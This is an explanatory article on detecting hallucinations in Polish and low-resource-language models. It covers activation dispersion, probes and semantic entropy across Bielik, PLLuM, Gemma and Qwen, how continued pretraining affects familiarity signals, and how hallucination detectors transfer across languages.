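Activation dispersion depends on each neuron's share of the squared activity in a layer. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons have most of the activity, and the entropy is high when the activity is spread across many neurons. The smallest Bielik has 8,960 neurons per layer and the largest has 14,336, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

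Suppose a famous name produces activity of 9, 3, 3 and 1, and an invented name produces 7, 5, 5 and 1. The squares add up to 100 in both cases, so each square is a percentage share of the total.

| | Activity | Shares | IPR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name | 9, 3, 3, 1 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Invented name | 7, 5, 5, 1 | 0.49, 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.09 |

For the famous name, the IPR is $0.81^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.67$. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is about 1.5 for the famous name and 2.7 for the invented one.

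If we add a fifth neuron that fires at 30 for every question, it accounts for 90% of the total, and the two IPRs become almost identical, at 0.817 and 0.814. This is why Brzezinka clips values above the 99th percentile.

That cut-off was a somewhat lucky choice, since it gave the best result of the four tried on the smallest model, with an AUROC of 0.94 for entropy at the best layer. The other three gave 0.89 to 0.91 at their best layers, so the signal doesn't depend on the cut-off, but the layer where it appears does. At layer 22, where entropy did best with the 99th percentile, clipping at the 95th instead reduced the AUROC to 0.51.

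Brzezinka calls dispersion unsupervised because computing it takes no labels, but choosing the layer and the formula (entropy or IPR) does require them. For athletes, entropy at layer 22 worked best in the smallest model, while IPR at layer 35 worked best in the largest, where entropy reached only 0.90. A developer would still need a short list of famous and invented names to set up the detector.

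### Famous names against invented ones

The table gives the AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones, first for the better of the two dispersion measures and then for the probe.

| Model | Athletes | Cities | Writers | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| 7B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
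| 11B | 0.97 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 |

Signals from the model's output did much worse. On athletes, the entropy of the first answer token scored 0.68 to 0.83, and semantic entropy over five sampled answers scored 0.71 to 0.83. Five samples is fairly few, so semantic entropy might do somewhat better with more.

Each score in the table comes from 84 names and is the best of dozens of layers, so some of it could be luck. To estimate what chance alone would produce, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times for dispersion and 1,000 times for the probe. The scores for athletes are well above the resulting chance threshold of 0.70 to 0.74, and none of the shuffles matched them. In a second check, Brzezinka chose the layer using a random half of the names and scored it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. Dispersion averaged 0.93 to 0.97 and the probe 0.98 to 0.99,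 less than 0.02 below the original scores for every model.

The signal is clearly real, but 84 names are too few to rank the models. Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences smaller than about 0.05. The test is also easy, and if every model scores close to 1, it can't show whether familiarity improves with model size. However, Brzezinka's follow-up the same month, which used names of graded popularity, found a stronger signal in the larger Bielik models.

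The signal may come from attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In English, Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the "unknown" direction to Gemma 2 made the heads that retrieve a person's attributes pay less attention to the name. Something similar may happen in Bielik, where attention was more spread out for invented athletes (AUROC 0.84 to 0.99). However, no small set of heads is responsible, since only one or two heads in each model were among the 20 best for all four kinds of name.

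### Could spelling explain it?

Brzezinka's best evidence that the signal reflects familiarity comes from comparing famous names with obscure real ones. Both are natural Polish, whereas an invented name might stand out only because of its spelling. Dispersion separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, and the probe did so almost perfectly. Dispersion was no better at separating famous athletes from invented ones.

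Name length explains little of the separation between famous and invented names. The number of tokens in an athlete's name distinguishes famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68 under the smaller models' tokenizer and 0.61 under the larger models'. For writers and musicians, token count does no better than guessing.

The comparison between obscure and invented athletes is less reassuring. If the models knew equally little about both, and only familiarity mattered, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. For dispersion, it was 0.70 and 0.74 in the two smaller models and 0.82 and 0.81 in the two larger ones. For the probe, it was 0.82 to 0.91. The smallest model's 0.70 is about what choosing the best of many layers can produce by chance, but the larger models distinguish the two groups. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much of the main result comes from the form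 of the names. Part of that separation may be real familiarity, since an obscure athlete could appear a few times in 1.1 trillion tokens.

Brzezinka's follow-up is a harder test, comparing invented names with real ones whose Wikipedia pages range from heavily visited to almost unvisited. A simple classifier that uses only the letters of each name reaches an AUROC of up to 0.79. The probe on the largest Bielik scores 0.93, so it detects more than spelling. Dispersion scores only 0.75, which is no better than the letters alone. Its near-perfect scores in the first study seem to depend on the real names being very famous.

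As another check, Brzezinka also ran all the Polish lists through two of the multilingual Gemma-4 models. Dispersion separated famous from invented cities and writers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00, but athletes and musicians with only 0.66 to 0.87. The athlete and musician lists contain the most people who are famous mainly in Poland, and the Gemma models described 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. If the signal depended only on how the names look, there would be no obvious reason for it to weaken on the names Gemma has learned least about.

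### A change of wording

Brzezinka also trained probes on one kind of name and tested them on another. The probes transferred almost perfectly among athletes, writers and musicians, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on cities did worst, separating famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.64 in the 7-billion-parameter model and famous from invented musicians with an AUROC of 0.65 in the largest model.

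The question about cities was also worded differently, with "Czym jest" ("What is") instead of "Kim jest" ("Who is"). To test whether the wording affected the results, Brzezinka asked about both cities and writers again with "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"). A probe trained on writers then scored practically 1.00 on cities in all four models. When the probe was trained on cities and tested on writers, scores fell from 0.98 in the smallest model to 0.82 in the largest. Brzezinka suspects that city names form a tighter group in the activations, so a boundary fitted to them generalises less well, but did not test this.

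The wording problem matters for other languages because translating a question changes every word around the name. A probe may fail on translated questions because it learned the original phrasing, even if the model is just as familiar with the names.

### Recognising athletes and describing them

Brzezinka also checked what the models wrote about the athletes. Each model answered every question five times, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes in two ways. Strict grading checked whether an answer was factually correct. Lenient grading required the right person and sport and no important invented achievement, but allowed small omissions and answers cut off by the length limit. The table shows how many of the 42 athletes passed.

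| Requirement | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, all five answers correct | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Lenient, all five correct | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Lenient, at least three correct | 19 | 36 | 34 | 41 |

The familiarity signal hardly changes from the first column to the last, while the strict count rises from 0 to 19. Small models often identify a famous athlete correctly and then add a title the athlete never won. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are separate properties that develop at different rates.

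The strict counts exaggerate the contrast, though. If each answer had an independent 85% chance of passing, only about 19 of 42 athletes would pass five times in a row, and with a 54% chance, about two would. The strict grader also failed some correct answers because they were cut off. Under the loosest requirement, the 4.5-billion-parameter model already passes for 36 athletes. Reliability improves with each model on the first two measures, but "0 of 42" doesn't mean the smallest model has no knowledge of famous athletes.

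The grading also depends on Claude models, which both judged the answers and grouped them for semantic entropy. A shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect both steps. Brzezinka checked 615 of the lenient verdicts by hand and found two anomalies. One involved an answer that said Ewa Swoboda won a European indoor title in 2018, a year with no European indoor championships. The lenient grader rejected this answer, but the strict one accepted it. In Brzezinka's follow-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 regraded 960 answers, and its verdicts matched Claude's on 90% of them. Those answers came from a newer set of questions, so the agreement supports the grading method more than the counts in the table.

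### Detecting errors about famous people

A more useful detector would separate right from wrong answers about people the model recognises. Brzezinka tried this on the 42 famous athletes, counting an athlete as correct if all five answers passed the lenient grader. In the largest model, 33 athletes were correct and 9 were not. Dispersion separated them with an AUROC of 0.68, slightly worse than the 0.70 from the entropy of the first answer token. The 0.68 came from layer 1, where the model has barely begun to process the question, so it is probably noise.

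The probe reached 0.93 in the same test, but that score is hard to interpret with only nine errors. In the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 0.71, below the 0.82 from a single random shuffle of the labels. Too little data may be part of the problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 160 labelled questions for a robust correctness probe in English, and Brzezinka had 42 athletes.

Dispersion has a more basic limitation because it is a single number, measured before the answer begins, and mainly reflects whether the name is familiar. Activity concentrates when the model reads "Robert Lewandowski", whether the answer then describes him correctly or credits him with an invented world championship. Dispersion at the end of the question may therefore not indicate an error in a particular claim later in the answer.

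Semantic entropy is more likely to detect wrong answers because it uses the answers themselves, and an invented title may change from one answer to the next. In the three larger models, it separated athletes the models got right from those they got wrong with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87. These results are not directly comparable with those for dispersion because they cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones that the models mostly get wrong. A detector can therefore score well by flagging unfamiliar names.

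Brzezinka's follow-up compares the methods more fairly, testing them all on the same 240 real people and cities and counting a name as correct if most of the five answers about it are correct. For the largest Bielik, semantic entropy scored 0.81, the probe 0.76 and dispersion 0.68. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Many of these names are obscure, so familiarity alone still helps to predict errors.

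Semantic entropy still misses errors that a model repeats, and this may matter more as models improve. Average entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, so the largest model tends to give the same answer repeatedly when it recognises a name, even if that answer includes a false title.

### The same limit in English

The weakness also appears in English. Cheang and colleagues studied it with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how far its probabilities for the next word shifted. They counted an error as dependent on something the model had learned about that person if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 other errors.

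When the model answers correctly, its early layers build a representation of the person. Attention in the middle layers carries this to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues found that errors that depend on the name arise through the same process. For errors that don't, little information about the person reaches the last token, so its activations are similar across unknown names, which makes these errors easy for a probe to detect.

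This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used attention to the name to define the two kinds of error. But when they also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token, errors that depended on the name again behaved like correct answers.

Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues used agreement among five answers to detect errors, and achieved an AUROC of 0.84 for errors unrelated to the name but only 0.62 for errors that depended on it. Training the model to refuse also worked less well for errors that depended on the name. After training on unrelated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on name-dependent errors, it refused only 33%.

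Models may still have some signal of correctness besides familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an early Gemma chat model, leaving out the questions it refused. One direction, read just before the answer began, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than guessing but far below the near-perfect scores for recognising famous names. In ordinary text, the same direction was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

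An invented championship for Lewandowski looks like an error that depends on the name, although Brzezinka did not run the blocking test that would confirm it. Such errors may make up a larger share of a model's errors as it learns more about a subject. For the least popular people in Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, and about 1% of its errors depended on the name. For the most popular, it answered 52% correctly, and about 29% of its errors depended on the name. If Polish names follow the same pattern, a Bielik model trained on more Polish text would make fewer errors about Polish athletes, but familiarity signals would miss a larger share of them.

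## What continued pretraining changes

Telling famous names from invented ones was too easy to show whether training on Polish text improves the signal. In a second study, dated July 15, 2026, Brzezinka used names at every level of popularity and added models from three other families. The study also compares two models before and after Polish training, which is the most direct evidence here of how continued pretraining affects familiarity.

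### Ten levels of popularity

The new list again covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each kind, Brzezinka ranked real subjects of Polish Wikipedia articles by page views over 12 months and took 30 names from each decile. The list has 1,200 real names and 240 invented ones, 60 of each kind. The number of tokens in a name is barely useful for telling real names from invented ones (AUROC 0.50 to 0.57).

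Brzezinka trained a probe for each model to separate names in the three most popular deciles from invented ones. The probe's score is the estimated probability that a name is real. Each name used in training got its score from a version of the probe trained without it. If the activations reflect how familiar a name is, and not just whether it exists, names with more page views should get higher scores.

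Spearman correlation measures this. It ranks the names once by page views and once by score, and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of name $i$, and no two names tie, then for $n$ names

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the following made-up example with five athletes, both models score every invented name below 0.5.

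| | Page views | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete 1 | 200,000 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Athlete 2 | 40,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Athlete 3 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Athlete 4 | 700 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Athlete 5 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Both models separate real names from invented ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the squared rank differences add up to 8 for model A and 18 for model B, so the rank correlations are 0.6 and 0.1. Only model A has a graded signal, which a developer could use to treat a little-known athlete more cautiously than a star. The developer could tell from model B's scores only that both athletes are probably real.

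In a pilot on the 336 real names from the first study, the correlation averaged 0.75 across six models. Correlations on the new list are much lower, probably because the old list consisted mostly of very famous and very obscure names, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### Twelve models compared

The table shows the average correlation over the four kinds of name, along with the model that each Polish one started from.

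| Model | Starting model | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik 4.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik 7B | Bielik 11B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik 11B | Mistral 7B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| PLLuM 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM 12B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | – | 0.093 | 0.111 |
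| Gemma-4 12B | – | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | – | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 4B | – | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 0.111 | 0.130 |

With the probe, all seven Polish models have correlations between 0.28 and 0.57, and none of the multilingual models exceeds 0.11. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3 hardly improves between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest Bielik has a far higher correlation than Qwen3 at either size. Dispersion shows a similar but less clear difference between the groups, and PLLuM 4B has no graded signal by that measure.

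The probe still separates real names from invented ones in the multilingual models, with an AUROC of 0.87 in Gemma-4 12B and 0.86 in Qwen3 14B, close to the 0.90 in PLLuM 12B. However, the signal in the multilingual models is about equally strong for stars and for people whose pages almost nobody visits. It may therefore partly reflect the form of the names, which alone gives an AUROC of up to 0.79. The signal's rise with popularity in the Polish models is better evidence of familiarity than the separation of real from invented names.

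Views of Polish Wikipedia pages show what Polish readers look up today, which may differ from what Alibaba or Google collected for training some years ago. Qwen3 could therefore have a graded signal that follows a different order of popularity. This is less likely because Brzezinka got much the same results using the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each subject. Polish wording doesn't seem to be the obstacle for Gemma either, because asking the questions in English didn't strengthen its signal.

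The probe's design favours a positive correlation, because its training examples of "real" names are popular ones. But Brzezinka built the probe the same way for all twelve models, so the design can't easily explain why the probe finds a clear gradient in one group and almost none in the other.

The statistical evidence for the difference between the groups is weaker than its p-value of 0.0013 indicates. The average gap is 0.315, and of the 792 ways to label seven of the twelve models "Polish", only the true one gives a gap that large. But this test treats the models as independent, although members of a family share training text and methods. Brzezinka acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to four families. There are only six ways to label two of four families "Polish", so even a perfect split can't give a p-value below 1/6.

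### How developers built Bielik and PLLuM

Bielik and PLLuM both adapt existing models, although Brzezinka contrasts PLLuM with "Polish-native" Bielik. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bielik 7B v0.1* that they adapted the first Bielik from Mistral 7B because they had too little high-quality text to train from scratch, which would also have needed far more computing power. They continued its training on 36 billion tokens, including 22 billion in Polish, with the rest in English to limit forgetting.

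The largest current Bielik model has 50 layers, made by stacking two copies of Mistral's 32 layers and leaving out seven from each where the copies met (2 × (32 − 7) = 50). *Bielik 11B v3* reports that 54% of the documents in the model's further training were Polish and 20.5% were English.

The two smallest models needed an extra step because of their new tokenizer. Ociepa and colleagues built each new token's embedding from those of similar old tokens. They first trained only the embeddings and some duplicated outer layers on 56 billion tokens, then trained the whole model. They wanted to adapt the model to the new tokens without losing what Qwen had already learned.

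*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train a Polish model from scratch. The model had 7 billion parameters and its own Polish tokenizer, and was trained on about 180 billion tokens. It wrote grammatical Polish but "tends to hallucinate a lot", and other models of its size clearly beat it on the developers' tests. The developers blame the small amount of text, since English-centric models usually learn from trillions of tokens. The remark about hallucination is only an impression from reading the model's answers, but it suggests that a model trained only on local text may know less about the region than one that also inherits knowledge from English text.

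The team also tried adding Polish tokens to Llama 3.1's vocabulary and continuing pretraining on up to 10 billion tokens, but this worked less well than keeping the old vocabulary and training on the full collection. Results improved considerably after a final round of training on about 500 million tokens of selected text, which included questions and answers that another model had written from Polish Wikipedia. If later PLLuM models had similar training, some of their familiarity with Brzezinka's names could come from practice on questions about Wikipedia subjects.

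Bielik and PLLuM therefore differ mainly in how much further training they had. HIVE AI's *PLLuM*, the developers' description of the December 2025 versions that Brzezinka tested, puts the pretraining dataset at about 6.7 billion, apparently in words. That is far less than the 1.1 trillion tokens for the largest Bielik, and may be why Bielik 11B has the strongest gradient. But the two models also differ in size, starting point and later tuning.

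All seven Polish models have a higher correlation than any of the newer Qwen and Gemma models. They descend from Qwen, Mistral, Llama and, according to the hosting page *PLLuM-4B-base-2512* (2026), Gemma 3, so it is hard to attribute the difference to one unusually suitable starting model. This supports Polish training as the explanation, but only two teams did that training, and something else those teams did could still be responsible.

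### Two models before and after

The best evidence comes from running the same test on the original models behind PLLuM 8B and 12B.

| Pair | Original, probe | PLLuM, probe | Change, probe | Change, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B to PLLuM 12B | 0.102 | 0.277 | +0.175 | +0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to PLLuM 8B | 0.193 | 0.359 | +0.166 | +0.223 |

The two models in each pair have the same architecture, tokenizer and number of parameters, so none of these can explain the changes. Both changes are also too large to be due to chance in which names Brzezinka chose. With 300 names of each kind, an average correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, and both changes are several times that.

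The original Llama scores 0.193 without Polish adaptation, well above every Gemma-4 and Qwen3 model in the study. An English-centric model can therefore have a modest graded signal for Polish names before it is adapted to Polish, and unadapted models vary more than the two multilingual families alone suggest.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued pretraining on Polish text, although Brzezinka attributes the changes to that alone. The originals are base models, trained only to continue text, while the PLLuM versions are also instruction-tuned. According to HIVE AI, this tuning used about 163,000 examples, including roughly 70,000 that people wrote or selected in Polish. The tuning could affect the probe directly because it teaches a model to start answering at the end of a question, where Brzezinka reads the activations.

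Later tuning can also greatly change a model's answers. Kocoń and colleagues compared three generations of a larger PLLuM model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. On Polish quiz questions without supporting text, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points in two generations and rose by 31 in the other. Preference training is a separate step from instruction tuning, and these are changes in answers, not activations. Still, the 31-point rise happened without further pretraining on raw text, which shows how misleading it can be to compare models that were tuned differently.

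The problem is worse for signals that come from a model's output. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary pretraining makes a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers well calibrated, but that reinforcement learning can undo this. Comparing confidence before and after Polish adaptation would therefore require models at the same stage of tuning.

Instruction tuning in general is unlikely to create the gradient, because the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models are also instruction-tuned and still score at most 0.11. Tuning on Polish examples might contribute more. To settle this, someone could test three versions of each model: the original, PLLuM after continued pretraining, and PLLuM after instruction tuning. HIVE AI publishes base versions of the December 2025 models, so testing the second version should be possible. Testing Qwen2.5 and the old Mistral 7B would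 give similar comparisons for Bielik, but its added layers, and the new tokenizer in the smaller models, would make it harder to isolate the effect of training.

So far, the pairs support a fairly strong conclusion about Polish adaptation as a whole. Continued pretraining is probably the main cause of the change, since it supplies most of the models' additional Polish text, but two pairs from one team are not enough to determine its share.

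### Does more familiarity mean more correct answers?

Brzezinka also checked whether the largest model in each family answers more accurately about popular names. The test used 24 real names per decile, five answers per name and the first study's strict grading. Bielik 11B's share of correct answers rose from 0.06 in the least popular decile to 0.68 in the most popular. With so few names, the order of neighbouring deciles could easily change, but the overall rise is too large to be chance.

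The other models did much worse. PLLuM 12B's accuracy was 0.43 in the top decile and low elsewhere. It answered correctly at least three times out of five for only 25 of the 240 real names. Qwen3 14B did so for 7 names, and its accuracy was only 0.16 even in the top decile. Gemma-4 12B is harder to score because it often declined to answer, and the grader usually marked that as correct. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 0 to 0.25.

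PLLuM 12B thus has a moderately graded signal but gets few facts right about most of these people and places. Brzezinka didn't grade the original Mistral NeMo's answers, so we don't know how many of those 25 names that model would also have got right. The before-and-after evidence covers only familiarity, so we can't tell from it whether Polish training made PLLuM more accurate or less likely to hallucinate.

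The parallel rise in familiarity and accuracy within Bielik is also weaker evidence than it looks. A popular athlete appears in more training text than an obscure one, so the model has more chances to learn both the name and what the athlete won. Familiarity and accuracy would therefore rise together even if the familiarity signal added nothing to page views as a predictor of errors.

To test this, Brzezinka checked whether the probe still helps to predict errors after accounting for popularity and the kind of name. It did for both Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001), but the Qwen3 result deserves little weight because it depends on just seven names with mostly correct answers. For Bielik, one passage in the paper leaves the question open, while another presents these tests as an answer. The paper also describes the probe as better than popularity alone for deciding which questions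 to answer, yet it reports a worse error score for the probe (0.662) than for popularity (0.606). The familiarity signal may add something to popularity, but how much is unclear.

### What further training can damage

Continued pretraining changes the weights that hold a model's earlier knowledge and skills, so a model can get worse at some things as it learns a language. Developers usually mix in some English text to prevent this, as Bielik's and PLLuM's did. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tested how much the English text matters in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with either 20% English text or none, and repeated the Basque experiment on three other models.

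They measured each model's perplexity on new text in the language, which is lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability. They also gave each model multiple-choice tests written in the language and checked whether it could still learn from examples in the prompt, such as by picking the largest of three numbers after seeing a few solved cases. These are the results for Basque.

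| Model | Training | Perplexity | Basque tests (%) | Learning from examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| | With English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| | Without English | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| | With English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
| | Without English | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

Without English in its training data, Llama 2 learned to predict Basque text almost as well as with it, but gained little on the tests. Its ability to learn from examples fell almost to zero in the first few steps and only partly recovered, and its weights moved further in the first ten steps than in the whole run with English. Including English in just the first tenth of training prevented most of the harm. Llama 3.1, which started much better at Basque, lost very little without English. But English doesn't always protect a model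 fully. For Arabic, Llama 2's score for learning from examples fell from 44.7% to 32.6% even with English in the training data.

Elhady and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the Basque versions of Llama 2 gave to right and wrong answers. When the training data included English, wrong answers became less likely as training went on, while right ones stayed about as likely as before. Without English, both became much less likely at the start of training, and the gap between them remained much smaller. Confidence signals based on token probabilities need that gap. The two models have nearly the same perplexity in Basque, so a developer who checked only perplexity would miss the difference.

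Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, found that even light training lowered some models' scores. They adapted nine models to Québec French using 30 million tokens each, training small added sets of weights and leaving the original ones frozen. The weakest models gained most. After training on formal text, CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, improved from 27.5 to 35.7 at matching Québec expressions to their meanings, while the two models that had been best at this lost 1.4 and 2.2 points.

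CroissantLLM's score for reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7 during the same training. The test has only 178 questions, split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.3 on the measure used. The model may therefore have developed a strong preference for one answer rather than lost its ability to understand the text. Either problem would affect a detector of wrong answers.

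Mixing in standard French improved the reading score, which was 50.1 when standard French made up half of the training text and 40.8 for a mixed Québec collection without it. Knowledge of Québec expressions stayed the same, but the score for judging film reviews fell by 7.7 points, so the average over four standard French tests hardly changed. An overall benchmark score can hide such a trade-off, much as OLMo 2's multiple-choice results hid its loss of free recall in von Rad and colleagues' experiment.

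The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Training on formal text, especially literature, improved the models' knowledge of regional expressions, while training on forum posts and comments made eight of the nine worse at them. When Khan and colleagues removed literature from the mixture, perplexity on Québec French improved from 15.9 to 10.5, but CroissantLLM's score on expressions fell from 33.7 to 28.3. They think perplexity improved simply because the remaining text was easier to predict. A few billion words of news and encyclopedia articles might also improve familiarity with names more than a larger collection of forum posts would, but none of these studies tested that.

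Regional models differ so much in their training that results from one may not hold for another. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) list how much text was used for continued pretraining in ten languages and dialects. The amounts range from 85 million tokens for Québec French to at least 600 billion for Arabic, with 340 million for Galician, 4.2 billion for Basque and 400 billion for Hindi in between. A Galician model trained on so little text may write better Galician than the model it was built from without recognising many more Galician names.

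## Detecting hallucinations in languages with little training data

Many low-resource languages have no well-trained regional model, so their speakers rely on general ones. When asked for the seat of Irion County, Texas, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B correctly answers Mertzon in English and German, but answers Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, which tests whether detectors get worse along with the models. They found that detectors' performance usually drops much less than the models'. This result holds for some kinds of question, provided the detector has labelled examples in the language.

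### Four models and five tasks

The four models are instruction-tuned versions of Mistral (7 and 24 billion parameters) and Llama (8 and 70 billion). Three of the tasks test recall by asking for a place's capital, country or official language. Each has about 2,400 to 2,500 questions based on Wikipedia facts, and GPT-4o-mini translated the questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The other two tasks each have about 2,500 multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities, with four options per question and no Urdu version. A recall answer counts as a hallucination if it doesn't contain the reference answer, so even "I don't know" would count.

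The main detector is a probe that reads the model's final layer as it produces the first token of its answer. Datta and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions in a task and tested it on the rest. One version reads the layer's attention output, and the other reads its fully connected activations. The two performed similarly, and the figures below are for the second.

The other two detectors, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, sample 20 answers and need no labels for training. SelfCheckGPT fits a simple model of word sequences to the samples and measures how improbable the language model's main answer is under it. For semantic entropy, Datta and colleagues turned each answer into a vector with LaBSE, a multilingual model, and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. They did this instead of asking a language model which answers mean the same thing.

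The table shows averages over the four models, with a separate probe for each language.

| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | Probe AUROC, English | Probe AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Science | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

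On the recall tasks, accuracy is about 50 points lower in Bengali than in English, while the probe's AUROC drops by only 0.01 to 0.05. On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy falls less, but AUROC falls much more. Hindi results are broadly similar, as are Urdu results on the recall tasks. In German, the probe does better than in English on two tasks, reaching an AUROC of 0.90 on countries.

The sampling methods were weaker. On questions about capitals, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.71 in English to 0.61 in Bengali, and SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.74 to 0.66. On multiple-choice questions, neither method averaged above 0.62, even in English. SelfCheckGPT also seems to depend heavily on the number of samples. For Mistral 7B on questions about capitals in English, it scored 0.71 with 20 answers but averaged 0.58 over runs with 10, 15 and 20 answers. Datta and colleagues describe the variation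 with sample count as negligible, but their figures support that only for semantic entropy.

### Training on one language or several

Datta and colleagues trained the probe in three ways: on the test language, on English alone, and on all the languages together. These are the average AUROCs for capitals and science.

| Test language | Capitals: same language | Capitals: English only | Capitals: all | Science: same language | Science: English only | Science: all |
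|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | – |

On the three recall tasks, the English-trained probe averages only 0.53 to 0.64 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For Llama 70B on capitals in Bengali, it scores 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It sometimes does little better in German. On countries, it scores 0.57 in German, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on German.

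To explain this, Datta and colleagues imagine a probe that reads a single number from the activations. In English, the number is near −5 for wrong answers and near 5 for right ones. In Urdu, it is near 10 for wrong answers and near −10 for right ones. The number perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each language, but a rule learned from English would misclassify almost every Urdu answer.

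That extreme case would give an AUROC near 0, because the order is reversed. The actual scores are mostly a little above 0.5, so the pattern that separates right from wrong answers in English barely separates them in the other languages, and moving the threshold would not fix this.

Probes transfer better between languages on the multiple-choice tasks than on the recall tasks, possibly because the model starts its multiple-choice answers with A, B, C or D in every language. The final layer is closely tied to the next token, and in the recall tasks that token changes with the language. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 switches into the language of the answer in its last few layers, so a probe on an earlier layer might transfer better.

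Using more of the answer can also improve detection. When Datta and colleagues averaged the activations over up to ten tokens, the English-trained probe's score on countries rose from about 0.55 to 0.70 in both German and Urdu for the three smaller models. Averaging made almost no difference for official languages in Bengali. Transfer also varies between models. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that English-trained detectors scored 0.51 and 0.43 in Arabic on two Arabic-focused models, but 0.78 on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

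Training one probe on all the languages together nearly restores the same-language scores. But its training data still included about 2,000 labelled questions in Bengali, as many as the Bengali-only probe used. The result shows that one probe can serve several languages, but not that English labels reduce the need for Bengali ones. Datta and colleagues expect a modest number of labels in each language to be enough. That is plausible, given how few Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed in English, but this experiment didn't test smaller numbers.

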